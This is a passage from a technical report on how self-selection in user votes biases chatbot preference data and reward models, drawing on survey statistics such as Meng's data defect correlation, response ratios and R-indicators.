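If p is 58%, the formula gives 72%. The difference between the Bradley–Terry scores of A and B exactly triples, from 0.32 to 0.97. The effect in *HelpSteer3-Preference* may be smaller or larger, because some comparisons had a fourth or fifth rater whose dissent could be discarded under the rules, and because the preference for one answer over another varies between comparisons.

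Some disputed items are worth removing because a rater may have misread the prompt or missed a factual error. Wang and colleagues wanted to keep such mistakes out of *HelpSteer2*, so at the final step they dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. Across all stages of cleaning, they and their contractor excluded about half of all individual ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.71 to 0.79 in the final processing, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But removing disputed items would raise agreement whether the disputes came from carelessness or from real differences in taste.

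In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that how to treat disagreement depends on the raters' role. If raters apply the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for, disagreement can count as noise. If they serve as evidence of what a community prefers, or have a say as its representatives, their disagreement is part of the result. A developer who wants to measure the share of people who prefer a response can't treat every disagreement as an error, because a share of 58% implies that 42% disagree with the majority.

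The developer still has the discarded votes, unlike the opinions of users who never voted, and can put them back to see how much the result changes. People who download only the cleaned dataset cannot do this, and for them the removed comparisons are missing not at random.

Selection can depend on votes in less obvious ways. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes keeping the comparisons with the smallest gap between the scores that an already trained model implies for the winning and losing answers. If the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's, it is negative when the vote contradicts the model, so those comparisons are among the first kept. Swapping the winner and the loser could then change whether a comparison is kept. If the method ignored the sign of the gap, the vote would not affect which comparisons are kept.

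### Labelled prompts and actual chatbot use

To find out whether a labelled mix is skewed, a developer needs to know what people actually ask, and several large studies now offer evidence. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million messages sent from individual accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025, one from each sampled conversation. The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) analysed a million conversations from the company's chat website and developer service. The June edition (2026) covers chats together with Cowork, a product for longer tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts that people shared in return for free access to a chatbot.

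| Source | What the figure counts | Coding share |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Labelled comparisons | 21.9% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | 4.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | Australian WildChat conversations | 6.1% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude.ai conversations on computer and mathematical tasks | 35% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude conversations that mainly produced code or technical work | About 17% |

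*HelpSteer3-Preference* has about five times the share of code found in ChatGPT use, but a smaller share than the March figure for Claude. Differing definitions explain some of the spread, but the users and products also differ. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from its chat website to its developer service, where its coding tool runs. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. A developer can call a labelled mix skewed only in relation to a particular product.

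Nvidia took the general and scientific prompts in *HelpSteer3-Preference* from WildChat. Of WildChat's Australian conversations, 61% concerned work, against 37% in OpenAI's global data, though Ma and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison. Work's share was also above the global figure in their smaller samples from Canada, the United States, Britain and China, ranging from 41% to 84%, so the difference is not unique to Australia. People who accept free access in return for their transcripts may differ from other users, but timing could also explain a good part of the gap. Chatterji and colleagues found that work fell from 47% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 27% a year later, and Nvidia's WildChat prompts date from April 2024 or earlier.

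The way people use chatbots continues to change. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT is making and analysing images and other media, which accounts for 7.8% of messages. A dataset of text answers can't reflect that use. Use also varies within a week. The share of Claude conversations that are personal rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer who drew all its prompts from that week would collect far too many tax questions.

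Usage studies also leave out some conversations. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, gave their age as under 18, or were not logged in. People may be especially likely to delete or withhold conversations about health, money or confidential work. If those prompts are missing from both the labelled data and the usage study, the two prompt mixes can match closely even though neither reflects actual use.

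### Recording a prompt's chance of selection

When a developer uses a program to choose which stored prompts to label, the program can record the probability with which it selected each one, called the prompt's inclusion probability. This is better than only comparing categories afterwards. No one can record the equivalent probability for a user's decision to vote, because the user decides privately and the company sees only whether a vote arrived.

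Suppose the developer in the coding example had a million stored prompts, 300,000 of them about code, and randomly drew 8,000 of the coding prompts and 2,000 of the others. Each coding prompt had a 2.67% chance of selection, and each other prompt had a 0.286% chance. Each labelled prompt represents 1 divided by its selection probability, which is 37.5 stored prompts for code and 350 for the rest. The 5,600 coding votes for the short answer then represent 210,000 stored prompts, and the 800 non-coding votes for it represent 280,000. The total is 490,000 out of a million, the same 49% as before.

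With this method, the developer doesn't need to know which characteristic causes the bias. Weighting by the recorded probability corrects, on average, for everything that the program's choice was related to, including features of the prompts that nobody recorded, whereas weighting by topic corrects only for topic. Chatterji and colleagues used known sampling rates in this way for their usage study. They drew messages from a table that was already a sample, taken at a rate that had changed over time, so they adjusted the weights to match the total number of messages.

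The method requires every stored prompt to have some chance of selection. A program that always takes the most uncertain cases gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weight can restore them. Reserving part of the labelling budget for random draws from the whole store avoids this. Very small probabilities are also a problem. A prompt with a one-in-10,000 chance of selection counts as 10,000 prompts, so a few like it can dominate the estimate. If the program adapts to earlier votes, it has to save each probability at the time of the draw. Outsiders rarely have these records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the datasets available for analysis often lack detailed logs of how tasks reached raters.

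Even a perfect log covers only the prompts that the developer holds and may use. The developer can't send raters messages from users who have opted out of training, but it can often count those messages, so it knows how large that gap is. When a lawyer decides not to paste a contract into the chatbot, the developer has no record that a prompt is missing.

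## When selection becomes bias

An unrepresentative rater pool can still give the right preference share. The share is biased only when people who vote more often also tend to prefer a particular answer. Even a correlation too weak to notice can remove nearly all the value of a large dataset.

### Causes shared by voting and preference

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, explain the problem with a diagram adapted from the survey researcher Robert Groves. Arrows lead from the characteristics of the labeler, meaning anyone who supplies judgments for training, to that person's propensity to take part and propensity to give a certain label. If the same characteristics, or correlated ones, affect both propensities, the two are correlated and the collected labels are biased.

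Their example is a cyclist who resents cars parked in bike lanes. This person may be more eager than most people to label photographs of possible violations, and more likely to see a violation in an ambiguous photograph. These tendencies bias the labels only in combination. If cyclists signed up no more often than drivers, or if the photographs were so clear that everyone agreed about them, the labels would be right on average.

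Eckman and colleagues suspect that preference data are more exposed to this bias than factual labels, because preferences are opinions, which depend more on who is asked. If the people who take part are less likely than others to call a text toxic, a model trained on their labels will also classify fewer texts as toxic. They cite two studies in which models trained on labels from different groups, such as women and men, made different predictions.

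A developer could try to weaken either arrow. Recruiting people with more varied motives and backgrounds weakens the first, although many people have no interest in labelling data for AI. Training raters to apply the same standard weakens the second. That makes sense for bike lanes, but it would defeat the purpose of collecting preferences, since raters trained to agree no longer reveal their own.

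Bias can also arise more directly, in a way the diagram leaves out, when the judgment itself affects whether the person votes. For example, if users who preferred the short answer B left before they noticed the voting buttons, the votes would favour A even if those users matched the ones who preferred A in age, occupation and skill with computers. Recording more about the users would therefore not correct the bias.

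### Response rates as a warning sign

Studies conflict on whether surveys with low response rates are more biased, although a rate of 1% looks like evidence of serious bias. *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) combined 59 studies designed to measure nonresponse bias, for example by following up with people who had not answered or looking them up in administrative records. According to *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025), this analysis and an earlier one by Groves found that a survey's nonresponse rate was a poor guide to its average bias. Cornesse and Bosnjak's 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers concluded instead that lower response rates tend to go with more bias.

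Jabkowski and colleagues examined 776 European surveys conducted between 1999 and 2020. Response rates fell by 7 or 8 percentage points per decade, but bias did not rise. To measure bias without information about the people who refused, they looked at married respondents living in two-person households. Almost exactly half of the people in such households are women, so a large departure from half among the respondents is a sign of selection. This method tests for selection only on sex, so a survey could pass it and still miss most people who distrust the government.

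These surveys also typically had response rates of around 50%, so their stability offers little reassurance to a chatbot company that hears from one user in a hundred. The largest possible bias grows as the response rate falls, but the actual bias depends on which users don't respond.

For the same reason, collecting more responses doesn't reliably reduce bias. The US National Academies found no proof that raising a survey's response rate automatically reduces its bias, and noted that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people to respond may increase the bias of some estimates. A chatbot company could triple its votes with an insistent pop-up and get a more biased result if the extra votes came mostly from people who liked A.

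### Meng's identity

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives exactly how the response rate and the link between voting and preference combine. For each of the million comparisons, let Y be 1 if the person prefers A and 0 if the person prefers B. Let R be 1 if the person's vote enters the data and 0 if not. E denotes an average over the whole million, and f = E(R) is the fraction recorded.

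The share of recorded votes for A is E(RY)/E(R), and the true share is E(Y). The error is the difference between them:

error = E(RY)/E(R) − E(Y) = [E(RY) − E(R)E(Y)] / E(R).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. R takes only the values 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives

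error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of Y. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive if people who prefer A are more likely to vote and negative if they are less likely to. The second factor grows as the recorded fraction shrinks. The third measures how divided people are: if everyone preferred A, σ would be zero and any vote at all would give the right answer. The equation is exact and requires no assumption about why people vote, as long as the recorded votes are honest.

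Suppose the true share in the running example is 50%. The 5,800 votes for A out of 10,000 then overstate it by 8 points. With f = 0.01, the second factor is √99, or about 9.95, and σ is 0.5. The correlation is therefore 0.08 / (9.95 × 0.5), or about 0.016.

A correlation of 0.016 matters here, although most researchers would dismiss it as negligible. If all 10,000 votes came from people who prefer A, the error would be 50 points, but the correlation would still be only about 0.1. It can't be much higher because, when so few people vote, knowing a person's preference doesn't help much to predict whether they voted. In a survey with a 56% response rate, by contrast, a correlation of 0.1 on an evenly split question produces an error of only about 4 points.

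Another measure of the damage is the size of the random sample that would give an equally accurate answer. The typical error of a random sample of n people is σ/√n. Setting 0.5/√n equal to 0.08 gives n = 39. If the company had picked 40 comparisons at random and persuaded all of those users to vote, it could have expected a slightly more accurate answer than it got from 10,000 volunteers.

### An election and a vaccination campaign

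Nobody can calculate ρ from the votes alone, because R equals 1 for every vote in the data. But after an election, each candidate's true share of the vote is public. Meng compared the 2016 American presidential results with unweighted answers from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people, counting only respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. Across the states, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and appearing in the data was about −0.005.

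Meng then applied this correlation, which came from a real and well-regarded survey, to a hypothetical pool of all the campaign's polls. By a very rough guess, those polls might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. In an evenly divided electorate, the correlation would mean that Trump's supporters responded at a rate just 0.1 percentage points lower than everyone else's. The pooled polls would show him with 47.5% instead of 50%, and the 2.3 million responses would be only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

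Trump's actual result also lay further outside the survey's margin of error in states with more voters, a pattern that chance would not produce. The usual 95% interval contained his result only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont. Larger states had more respondents and therefore narrower margins, but the error from selection did not shrink as the margins did. Meng sums this up as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Some of the gap may have come from people who changed their minds or hid their views, but the calculation assumes that nobody did.

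The errors were larger in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared two surveys with the government's record of first COVID-19 vaccinations. One survey collected about 25,000 responses a week from Facebook users, and its estimates between May and September 2021 were too high by an average of 37 percentage points. The other, a telephone survey of randomly selected people, collected about 2,700 responses a week and had an average error of 14 points. In a typical week, the Facebook estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of 2 people, and the telephone estimate was as accurate as one from a random sample of 9.

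The answers in both surveys were weighted, but 74% of the weighted Facebook sample still had a college education, compared with 13% of Indian adults. The telephone survey is more troubling for anyone who relies on weighting, because its estimate was 14 points off even though its weighted sample closely matched the census on age, gender, education and urban-rural balance. Yang and colleagues suggest that other differences between people who answered and people who didn't could explain this gap. They add that the official records may contain errors and that some unvaccinated people may have claimed to be vaccinated, so selection may not account for all of it.

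The American version of the Facebook survey had about twice the data defect correlation of the Indian one, but its error of 12 points was less than a third as large. It collected ten times as many responses from a much smaller population, so the second factor in Meng's equation was far lower. The data defect correlation alone therefore doesn't show how wrong an estimate is.

Yang and colleagues also found that a survey can get a level badly wrong and still track changes in it. The Indian Facebook survey typically missed the level of vaccination by 39 points, but it missed the change from one week to the next by only 0.3 points. The people who responded in one week were unrepresentative in much the same way as those who responded the week before, so most of the error canceled out when one week's estimate was subtracted from the next. The same could be true for a chatbot company that tracks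 the same comparison every month. Its 58% might be wrong, but a rise to 62% could still reflect a real change in taste, provided that voting habits had stayed the same. If the company had moved the voting buttons in between, the rise might reflect a change in those habits instead.

### The response ratio and the reward model

A reward model works with odds rather than percentages, and selection affects odds in a simple way. Take one pair of answers, and let p be the true share of people who prefer A. Suppose people who prefer A vote at rate a, and people who prefer B vote at rate b. The recorded odds in favour of A are then

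(p × a) / ((1 − p) × b) = k × p/(1 − p),

where k = a/b is the response ratio. If true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the natural logarithm of the true odds is the difference between the two answers' scores, r_A − r_B. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

recorded log-odds = (r_A − r_B) + log k.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model brings its predicted shares as close as possible to the shares in the recorded data, however those data came about. If the recorded shares obey the formula, the match is exact with unlimited data. When votes are missing, the reward model therefore learns the true difference in scores plus log k. In the running example, with a true share of 50%, k is 1.16%/0.84%, or 1.38, so the model learns a difference of log 1.38, or 0.32, when the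 true difference is 0.

Real values of k could be further from 1. The rough estimate for Meta's BlenderBot 3 in an earlier section implies that users who disliked a message were about three times as likely to react to it as users who liked one, a log ratio of about 1.1. That estimate is for thumbs on single messages, though, and the ratio may differ for side-by-side votes.

The number of votes does not appear in the formula. Suppose the company made voting so easy that 69.6% of people who prefer A and 50.4% of people who prefer B took part. It would receive 600,000 votes instead of 10,000, but 58% would still favour A because k would still be 1.38. The margin of error would shrink from one point to about a tenth of a point, but the estimate would be just as biased. To reduce the shift, the company has to raise the response rate of people who prefer B by a larger proportion than that of people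 who prefer A.

This is consistent with Meng's equation. Recording a larger fraction reduces the error if the correlation stays the same, but here the correlation rose from 0.016 to 0.196. Whether the correlation or the ratio stays steady as more people respond depends on why they respond. Meng's figure of 400 assumes the same correlation as in a survey that had reached only about 0.03% of voters. If the ratio had stayed steady instead, the 2.3 million responses would have been worth even less.

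### When the ratio follows a feature of the answers

For one pair of answers, log k distorts one difference in scores. But a reward model learns from many pairs and uses them to score answers nobody has voted on, so it matters whether k follows a pattern across pairs.

Some selection patterns do not bias the data. Suppose people who prefer the left-hand answer are more likely to vote, perhaps because its button is closer to the cursor. If the company randomly chooses which answer goes on the left, each answer has this advantage in half of its appearances. The extra votes then cancel out, so the recorded odds equal the true odds.

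A pattern tied to the content of the answers does not cancel out. Suppose warmth has no effect on which answer people prefer, but people who prefer the warmer of two answers vote 1.38 times as often as those who prefer the other. When both answers are equally warm, k is 1. The reward model will then learn an unjustified bonus of 0.32 for warmth. If 55% of people prefer a plain answer to a warm one, the plain answer will receive only 47% of the votes, so the model will rank the warm answer higher.

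With k at 1.38, the plain answer still gets 74% of the votes if 80% of people prefer it. The less popular answer wins only when the plain answer's true share is between 50% and 58%. But when a developer chooses between successive versions of one chatbot, the true share for the better version may often fall in that range.

The Bradley–Terry formula can fit such a pattern exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that the formula fits whenever each answer can be given a positive number so that the odds for each pair equal the first answer's number divided by the second's. True preferences that follow Bradley–Terry have this form. So does k in the warmth example, if every warm answer is given 1.38 and every plain answer 1. Multiplying the true odds by k gives odds of the same form. The formula therefore fits as well as it would without selection, and each warm answer's score includes the bonus for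 warmth.

A similar process may explain why the chatbot that Meta trained on Love reactions tended to say goodbye, since users often gave those reactions at the end of a chat.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes another social chatbot, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 model, whose developers watch for such habits by comparing how often features such as emojis or stock phrases occur in preferred and rejected answers. The comparison can expose a feature that is gaining too much influence, but it can't distinguish between people liking emojis and people who like emojis clicking more, since both would make emojis more common in preferred answers.

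Later training can enlarge a small error in the scores. If training strikes the best possible balance between the score and the penalty for moving away from the original model, the odds that the chatbot gives answer A rather than B equal its original odds multiplied by

e^((r_A − r_B)/β),

where β is the constant that sets the strength of the penalty. An error of log k in the score difference therefore multiplies the odds by k^(1/β). With k at 1.38 and β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 25. Training in practice stops short of this optimum and β varies, so the factor only illustrates how a modest skew in voting could become a conspicuous habit in the chatbot.

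### Learning a function instead of an average

Eckman and colleagues point out that developers collect labels to learn patterns that predict the labels of new items, not to estimate what proportion of the population finds a post offensive. One could therefore object that Meng's equation, which concerns a population average, has little bearing on reward models. Eckman and colleagues do not go that far, and they still regard selection bias as a risk to training.

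The objection is right about one kind of selection. In the earlier example, users voted more often on code, which raised the overall share for A from 46% to 58%, but the votes within each kind of prompt were representative. A reward model that reads the prompt can still learn the correct shares, 70% for A on code and 40% elsewhere, and the extra votes on code only make the first more precise. This kind of selection is harmless because k equals 1 once everything the model receives as input is held fixed.

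Even then, the model has to be flexible enough to learn both figures. Pukdee and colleagues' result implies that when no set of scores can match all the recorded shares, training gives most weight to the comparisons that appear most often in the data. The mix of votes then affects the scores, as it did for the developer whose model could learn only one preference about length.

Disagreement between people can have the same effect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) used Pew Research Center polls to calculate how far the mix of comparisons would have to move from an even spread to change the ranking of options learned from different groups' pooled preferences. On many questions, the groups answered so similarly that a single set of scores would probably have suited them all. Developers have more reason to worry about the mix when groups disagree more.

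The objection fails when something outside the model's inputs affects both voting and preference. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. If the data don't record who is an expert, a model may attribute this preference to the question rather than to the person asking. The problem comes from who judges which texts, so it arises even if everyone votes. Whether it causes harm depends on whom the model is meant to serve. A model that learns to answer specialized questions technically will suit the experts who usually ask them, but not a patient who asks the same thing.

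Unequal voting rates add a second error, which distorts the estimate even for people who already ask these questions. Suppose doctors and patients ask a question equally often, and 70% of the doctors and 20% of the patients prefer a technical answer, A, to another answer, B. A's true share is then 45%. Doctors vote 4% of the time and patients 1% of the time, and within each group the chance of voting doesn't depend on which answer a person prefers. Out of every 1,000 people in each group, 28 doctors and 2 patients vote for A, while 12 doctors and 8 patients vote for B. A gets 30 of the 50 votes, or 60%.

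People who prefer A vote 1.83 times as often as people who prefer B because a larger share of them are doctors, even though nobody in this example voted because of which answer they liked. This is an example of Groves's common cause, and a reward model given only the question and the two answers will learn the 60%. If the model were also given the user's profession, k would be 1 within each group and the model could learn both groups' shares correctly. The developer would still need to know how many doctors and patients ask the question to combine the shares into one figure.

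When the preference itself drives the decision to vote, no such input is available. The users who copied the short answer and left saw the same question and the same two answers as the users who stayed to vote. They could also have had the same profession, age and history with the chatbot. A reward model that received all of this information would still learn log k along with the preference.

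## Why the collected votes cannot reveal hidden selection

A company that knew the response ratio k could recover the true preference by subtracting log k from what its reward model had learned. But it can't work out k from the votes alone, however many it has. Two versions of the running example show why.

### Two worlds with the same votes

In the 58% world, people prefer A in 580,000 of the million comparisons and B in 420,000, and everyone votes 1% of the time. The company receives 5,800 votes for A and 4,200 for B, so its figure of 58% is correct.

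In the 50% world, the example from earlier sections, the million comparisons split evenly, but people who prefer A vote 1.16% of the time and people who prefer B vote 0.84% of the time. The company still receives 5,800 votes for A and 4,200 for B, but now its 58% is 8 points too high.

These counts are averages, and chance would move them a little. But it would move them in the same way in both worlds, because each comparison has the same chance of producing each result:

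| What the company sees | 58% world | 50% world |
|---|---|---|
| A vote for A | 58% × 1% = 0.58% | 50% × 1.16% = 0.58% |
| A vote for B | 42% × 1% = 0.42% | 50% × 0.84% = 0.42% |
| No vote | 99% | 99% |

If people decide independently of one another, any given set of a million results is therefore as likely in one world as in the other, so no test can tell the two worlds apart. A test is a rule that raises an alarm for some sets of results and not for others. If it raises the alarm 90% of the time in the 50% world, it will also raise it 90% of the time in the 58% world, where nothing is wrong.

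Many other worlds fit the same votes. If only 45% of people prefer A, response rates of 1.29% and 0.76% would produce them.

Recording more about the users doesn't solve the problem, because the same ambiguity remains within every group. If 65% of the votes from young programmers favour A, the true share in that group could be 65% if those who prefer A and those who prefer B are equally likely to vote, or 50% if those who prefer A are 1.86 times as likely to vote. Recording a characteristic helps when it explains why some people vote more than others, but the company can't tell from the votes whether it has recorded enough characteristics.

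### The general result

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that any model in which votes are missing not at random has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the data exactly as well. Part of the original model describes what the company can see, which is how many people vote and how they vote. The rest describes the preferences of people who stayed silent, and it comes entirely from the model's assumptions. The counterpart keeps the first part and replaces the assumed preferences with the ones that missing at random would imply. The fit stays the same because the data contain no information about the preferences that were replaced.

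In the running example, this procedure turns the 50% world into the 58% world. In the 50% world, people prefer A in 494,200 of the 990,000 silent cases, or 49.9%. If votes were missing at random, the silent cases would resemble the recorded ones, so the procedure replaces 49.9% with 58% and leaves every recorded vote unchanged.

Statisticians have tests that compare the two kinds of missing data, but each relies on an assumption about the shape of the complete data. Suppose users rate an answer from 1 to 10, and the analyst assumes that the whole population's ratings would form a symmetrical bell curve. If few recorded ratings are low, the test will indicate that dissatisfied users stayed silent. But the same ratings would appear if everyone were equally likely to respond and few people disliked the answer. Molenberghs and colleagues accept that such a test can help someone who already has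 strong reasons to believe the assumption, but those reasons cannot come from the recorded ratings.

Hammon and Zinn (2025) reach the same conclusion about opt-in online surveys in *Validating an Index of Selection Bias for Proportions in Non-Probability Samples*. Since no test is possible, they recommend checking how much the results change under different assumptions about who joined.

A partial exception arises when more than one question has missing answers. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) considers a strict form of missing at random, in which the pattern of gaps is unrelated to any of the incomplete answers among people with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose users can vote and answer a short satisfaction survey, and many do only one or neither. Among people who answered the survey, the company can compare voters with non-voters who have the same recorded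 characteristics. If the voters were more satisfied, the strict condition is false. If there is no difference, it could still be false. This test is not possible when only one question has missing answers.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train a reward model on user actions such as copying an answer. They recognize that satisfied users often copy nothing, and that people copy factual answers more readily than conversational ones. Their method, ImplicitRM, separately estimates the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that the user acts on it. They prove that its training objective is unbiased if it correctly estimates how likely each uncopied answer is to have pleased the user.

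That condition assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved. The copy rate, like the rate of Love reactions on Meta's chatbot, depends on both how many users like an answer and how many of those users act on it. A copy rate of 8% could mean that 80% of users like an answer and 10% of those users copy it, or that 40% like it and 20% of those users copy it. The data can't distinguish between these cases without a further assumption about how liking and copying vary between answers.

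ImplicitRM still did well in simulations. The researchers took datasets with a rating for every answer and hid some of the positive ratings, to imitate users who like an answer but don't copy it. On the HelpSteer dataset, ImplicitRM accounted for 31% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 12% for a model that treated every answer without a visible positive rating as disliked. The researchers could measure this improvement because they had kept a test set with complete ratings, which a company that only records what users copy doesn't have.

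### Reassuring signs and what they check

Collecting more votes reduces the error due to chance but, as the previous section showed, leaves the error from selection unchanged if k stays the same. In the 50% world, more votes would therefore only make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

Agreement among raters measures how similarly the people who voted judge the answers, and selection can raise it. Suppose users are evenly split between A and B, but A gets 58% of the votes. Two randomly chosen users would agree 50% of the time, and two randomly chosen voters would agree 51% of the time. If people who prefer A voted four times as often as people who prefer B, A would get 80% of the votes and two voters would agree 68% of the time. The raters would look more reliable even though the bias had grown from 8 points to 30.

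Agreement in real preference data is often low. The raters in Wu's experiment matched the recorded labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset only 56.1% of the time, and the dataset's original raters had agreed with Anthropic's researchers 63% of the time. A developer could raise such figures by removing inconsistent raters, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that doing so shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing these raters improves the data if they had no real opinions, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue is often the case, but it adds a new selection bias if they held different opinions and expressed them less consistently. Agreement among the remaining raters could rise in either case.

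Matching demographics show only that voters resemble the target population in the recorded characteristics. Suppose half of the users in the 50% world are under 40, and both age groups split evenly between A and B. Each group then supplies 5,000 votes, so the voters match the population's ages perfectly, yet they still give A 58%. The Indian telephone survey in the previous section may have had the same weakness, since its sample closely matched the census but its estimate was far off.

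### Accuracy on held-out votes

Developers usually set aside some of the votes, train the reward model on the rest, and measure how often it predicts the votes they set aside. This test can reveal that a model has memorized its training data instead of learning a general pattern, but it cannot reveal hidden selection, because both sets of votes went through the same selection.

Held-out accuracy can even favour the wrong model. In the earlier example about warmth, 55% of people prefer a plain answer to a warm one, but people who prefer the warm answer vote 1.38 times as often, so the plain answer gets only 47% of the votes. Suppose a developer has to choose between two reward models that differ only in how they rank these answers:

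| Model's ranking | Agreement with held-out votes | Agreement with all users |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer higher | 47% | 55% |
| Warm answer higher | 53% | 45% |

A developer who goes by held-out accuracy will choose the model that most users disagree with.

The same applies to calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted percentages match the actual ones. In the 50% world, a model that predicts 58% for A will look perfectly calibrated on held-out votes, while one that predicts the true 50% will seem to be 8 points off.

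Accuracy is also a coarse measure. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the winner and loser in some comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but changed the model's preferred answer in 11% of pairs. The swaps were random and did not change who voted, but the result suggests that a model's preferred answer can change in many pairs with little effect on its accuracy.

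To tell the 58% world from the 50% world, the company needs evidence from outside the votes it has, such as the preferences of randomly chosen people who did not vote.

### The R-indicator

Survey organizations have looked for a better warning sign than the response rate. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, proposed the R-indicator, where R stands for representativeness. It measures how much response propensities vary from person to person:

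R = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the response propensities).

R is 1 if everyone is equally likely to respond, and 0 if half the population is certain to respond and the other half is certain not to.

A Dutch household survey from 1998 shows why such a measure is useful. Interviewers raised the response rate from 47.2% after one month to 59.7% after two by contacting people again. Official registers showed that 15.0% of the people sampled had a parent born abroad. Among those who responded, the figure was 12.9% after one month and 12.5% after two, so the extra interviews slightly increased the error. Schouten and colleagues calculated R from region, ethnic background and age, and found that it fell as interviewers made more contact attempts, even though the rising response rate alone would have suggested that the survey was improving.

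R is much less informative when few people respond. In the 50% world, the propensities are 1.16% and 0.84%, each 0.16 percentage points from the average. The standard deviation is therefore 0.0016, and

R = 1 − 2 × 0.0016 = 0.997.

This value of R looks almost perfect even though the votes are 8 points off, because propensities around 1% can't vary much in absolute terms. Schouten and colleagues point out that R's lowest possible value rises as the response rate falls below one half. At a response rate of 1%, R can't go below about 0.80, even if 1% of people always vote and the rest never do.

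Dividing by the average propensity fixes the scale. The bias is approximately the covariance between propensity and preference divided by the average propensity. Since a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations,

largest possible bias = (standard deviation of propensities / average propensity) × (standard deviation of preferences).

The fraction in the first pair of brackets is the coefficient of variation, and the last term is 0.5 when people split evenly. For the 50% world, the formula gives 0.0016/0.01 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 points. The actual bias reaches this limit because the propensities vary only with preference. The Dutch survey also had a limit of about 8 points by the end, but at its response rate of about 60%, that limit corresponds to an R of roughly 0.8, compared with 0.997 in the 50% world.

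### Why estimated propensities miss the problem

These calculations used the true propensities, which no company knows. An analyst has to estimate them with a model that uses auxiliary variables to predict who responds. People with the same recorded characteristics get the same estimate. If the company in the 50% world knows only what kind of prompt each user typed, and preferences split evenly for every kind, it will find a response rate of 1% for each kind. The estimated R will be 1, and the estimated limit on the bias will be zero.

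The table compares true and estimated values in four cases, each with 10,000 votes from a million comparisons. The estimates use only whether a prompt involves code. In the last case, which is the example from the beginning of the report, users vote on 3% of code comparisons and 0.5% of the others.

| Case | True R | Estimated R | Estimated limit on bias | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% world | 1 | 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
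| 50% world | 0.997 | 1 | 0 points | 8 points |
| Even split, but only people who prefer A vote | 0.98 | 1 | 0 points | 50 points |
| More votes on code | 0.98 | 0.98 | 50 points | 12 points |

The estimate shows signs of a problem only in the last case, where the company can remove the bias by weighting the two kinds of prompt correctly, and not when every vote comes from people who prefer A.

Schouten and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that anyone reporting R should also list the auxiliary variables used to estimate it. They add that small samples inflate R. With only ten people, no characteristic would predict response well enough to enter the model, so the estimated R would be 1.

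Estimated propensities can still be informative if the auxiliary variables predict the answers people would have given. Boonstra, Little and colleagues tested this in *A simulation study of diagnostics for bias in non-probability samples* (2019), using simulated populations of 10,000 people, of whom about 5% took part. When an auxiliary variable had a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome and also affected who took part, the coefficient of variation followed the true bias fairly closely. When the correlation was 0.25, none of the diagnostics they tested was much use. When one variable predicted participation and an unrelated one predicted the outcome, propensity-based measures tended to indicate bias where there was none.

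Results from a real survey were also mixed. In *A Validation of R-Indicators as a Measure of the Risk of Bias*, Roberts, Vandenplas and Herzing (2020) used the Swiss part of the 2010 European Social Survey, which interviewed 1,506 of the 2,850 people selected. A follow-up survey had asked people who hadn't taken part some of the same questions, so the researchers could compare R with direct evidence of bias. They found R useful as a summary of risk. But larger biases in register data such as age and nationality did not always go with larger biases in the survey answers, and correcting the register biases did not always reduce the biases in the answers.

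For preference data, the obvious auxiliary variables are the kind of prompt, the user's country and how often the user visits. If none of them predicts whether someone prefers a warm answer to a plain one, a good R is little evidence that the votes on warmth are free of selection bias.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

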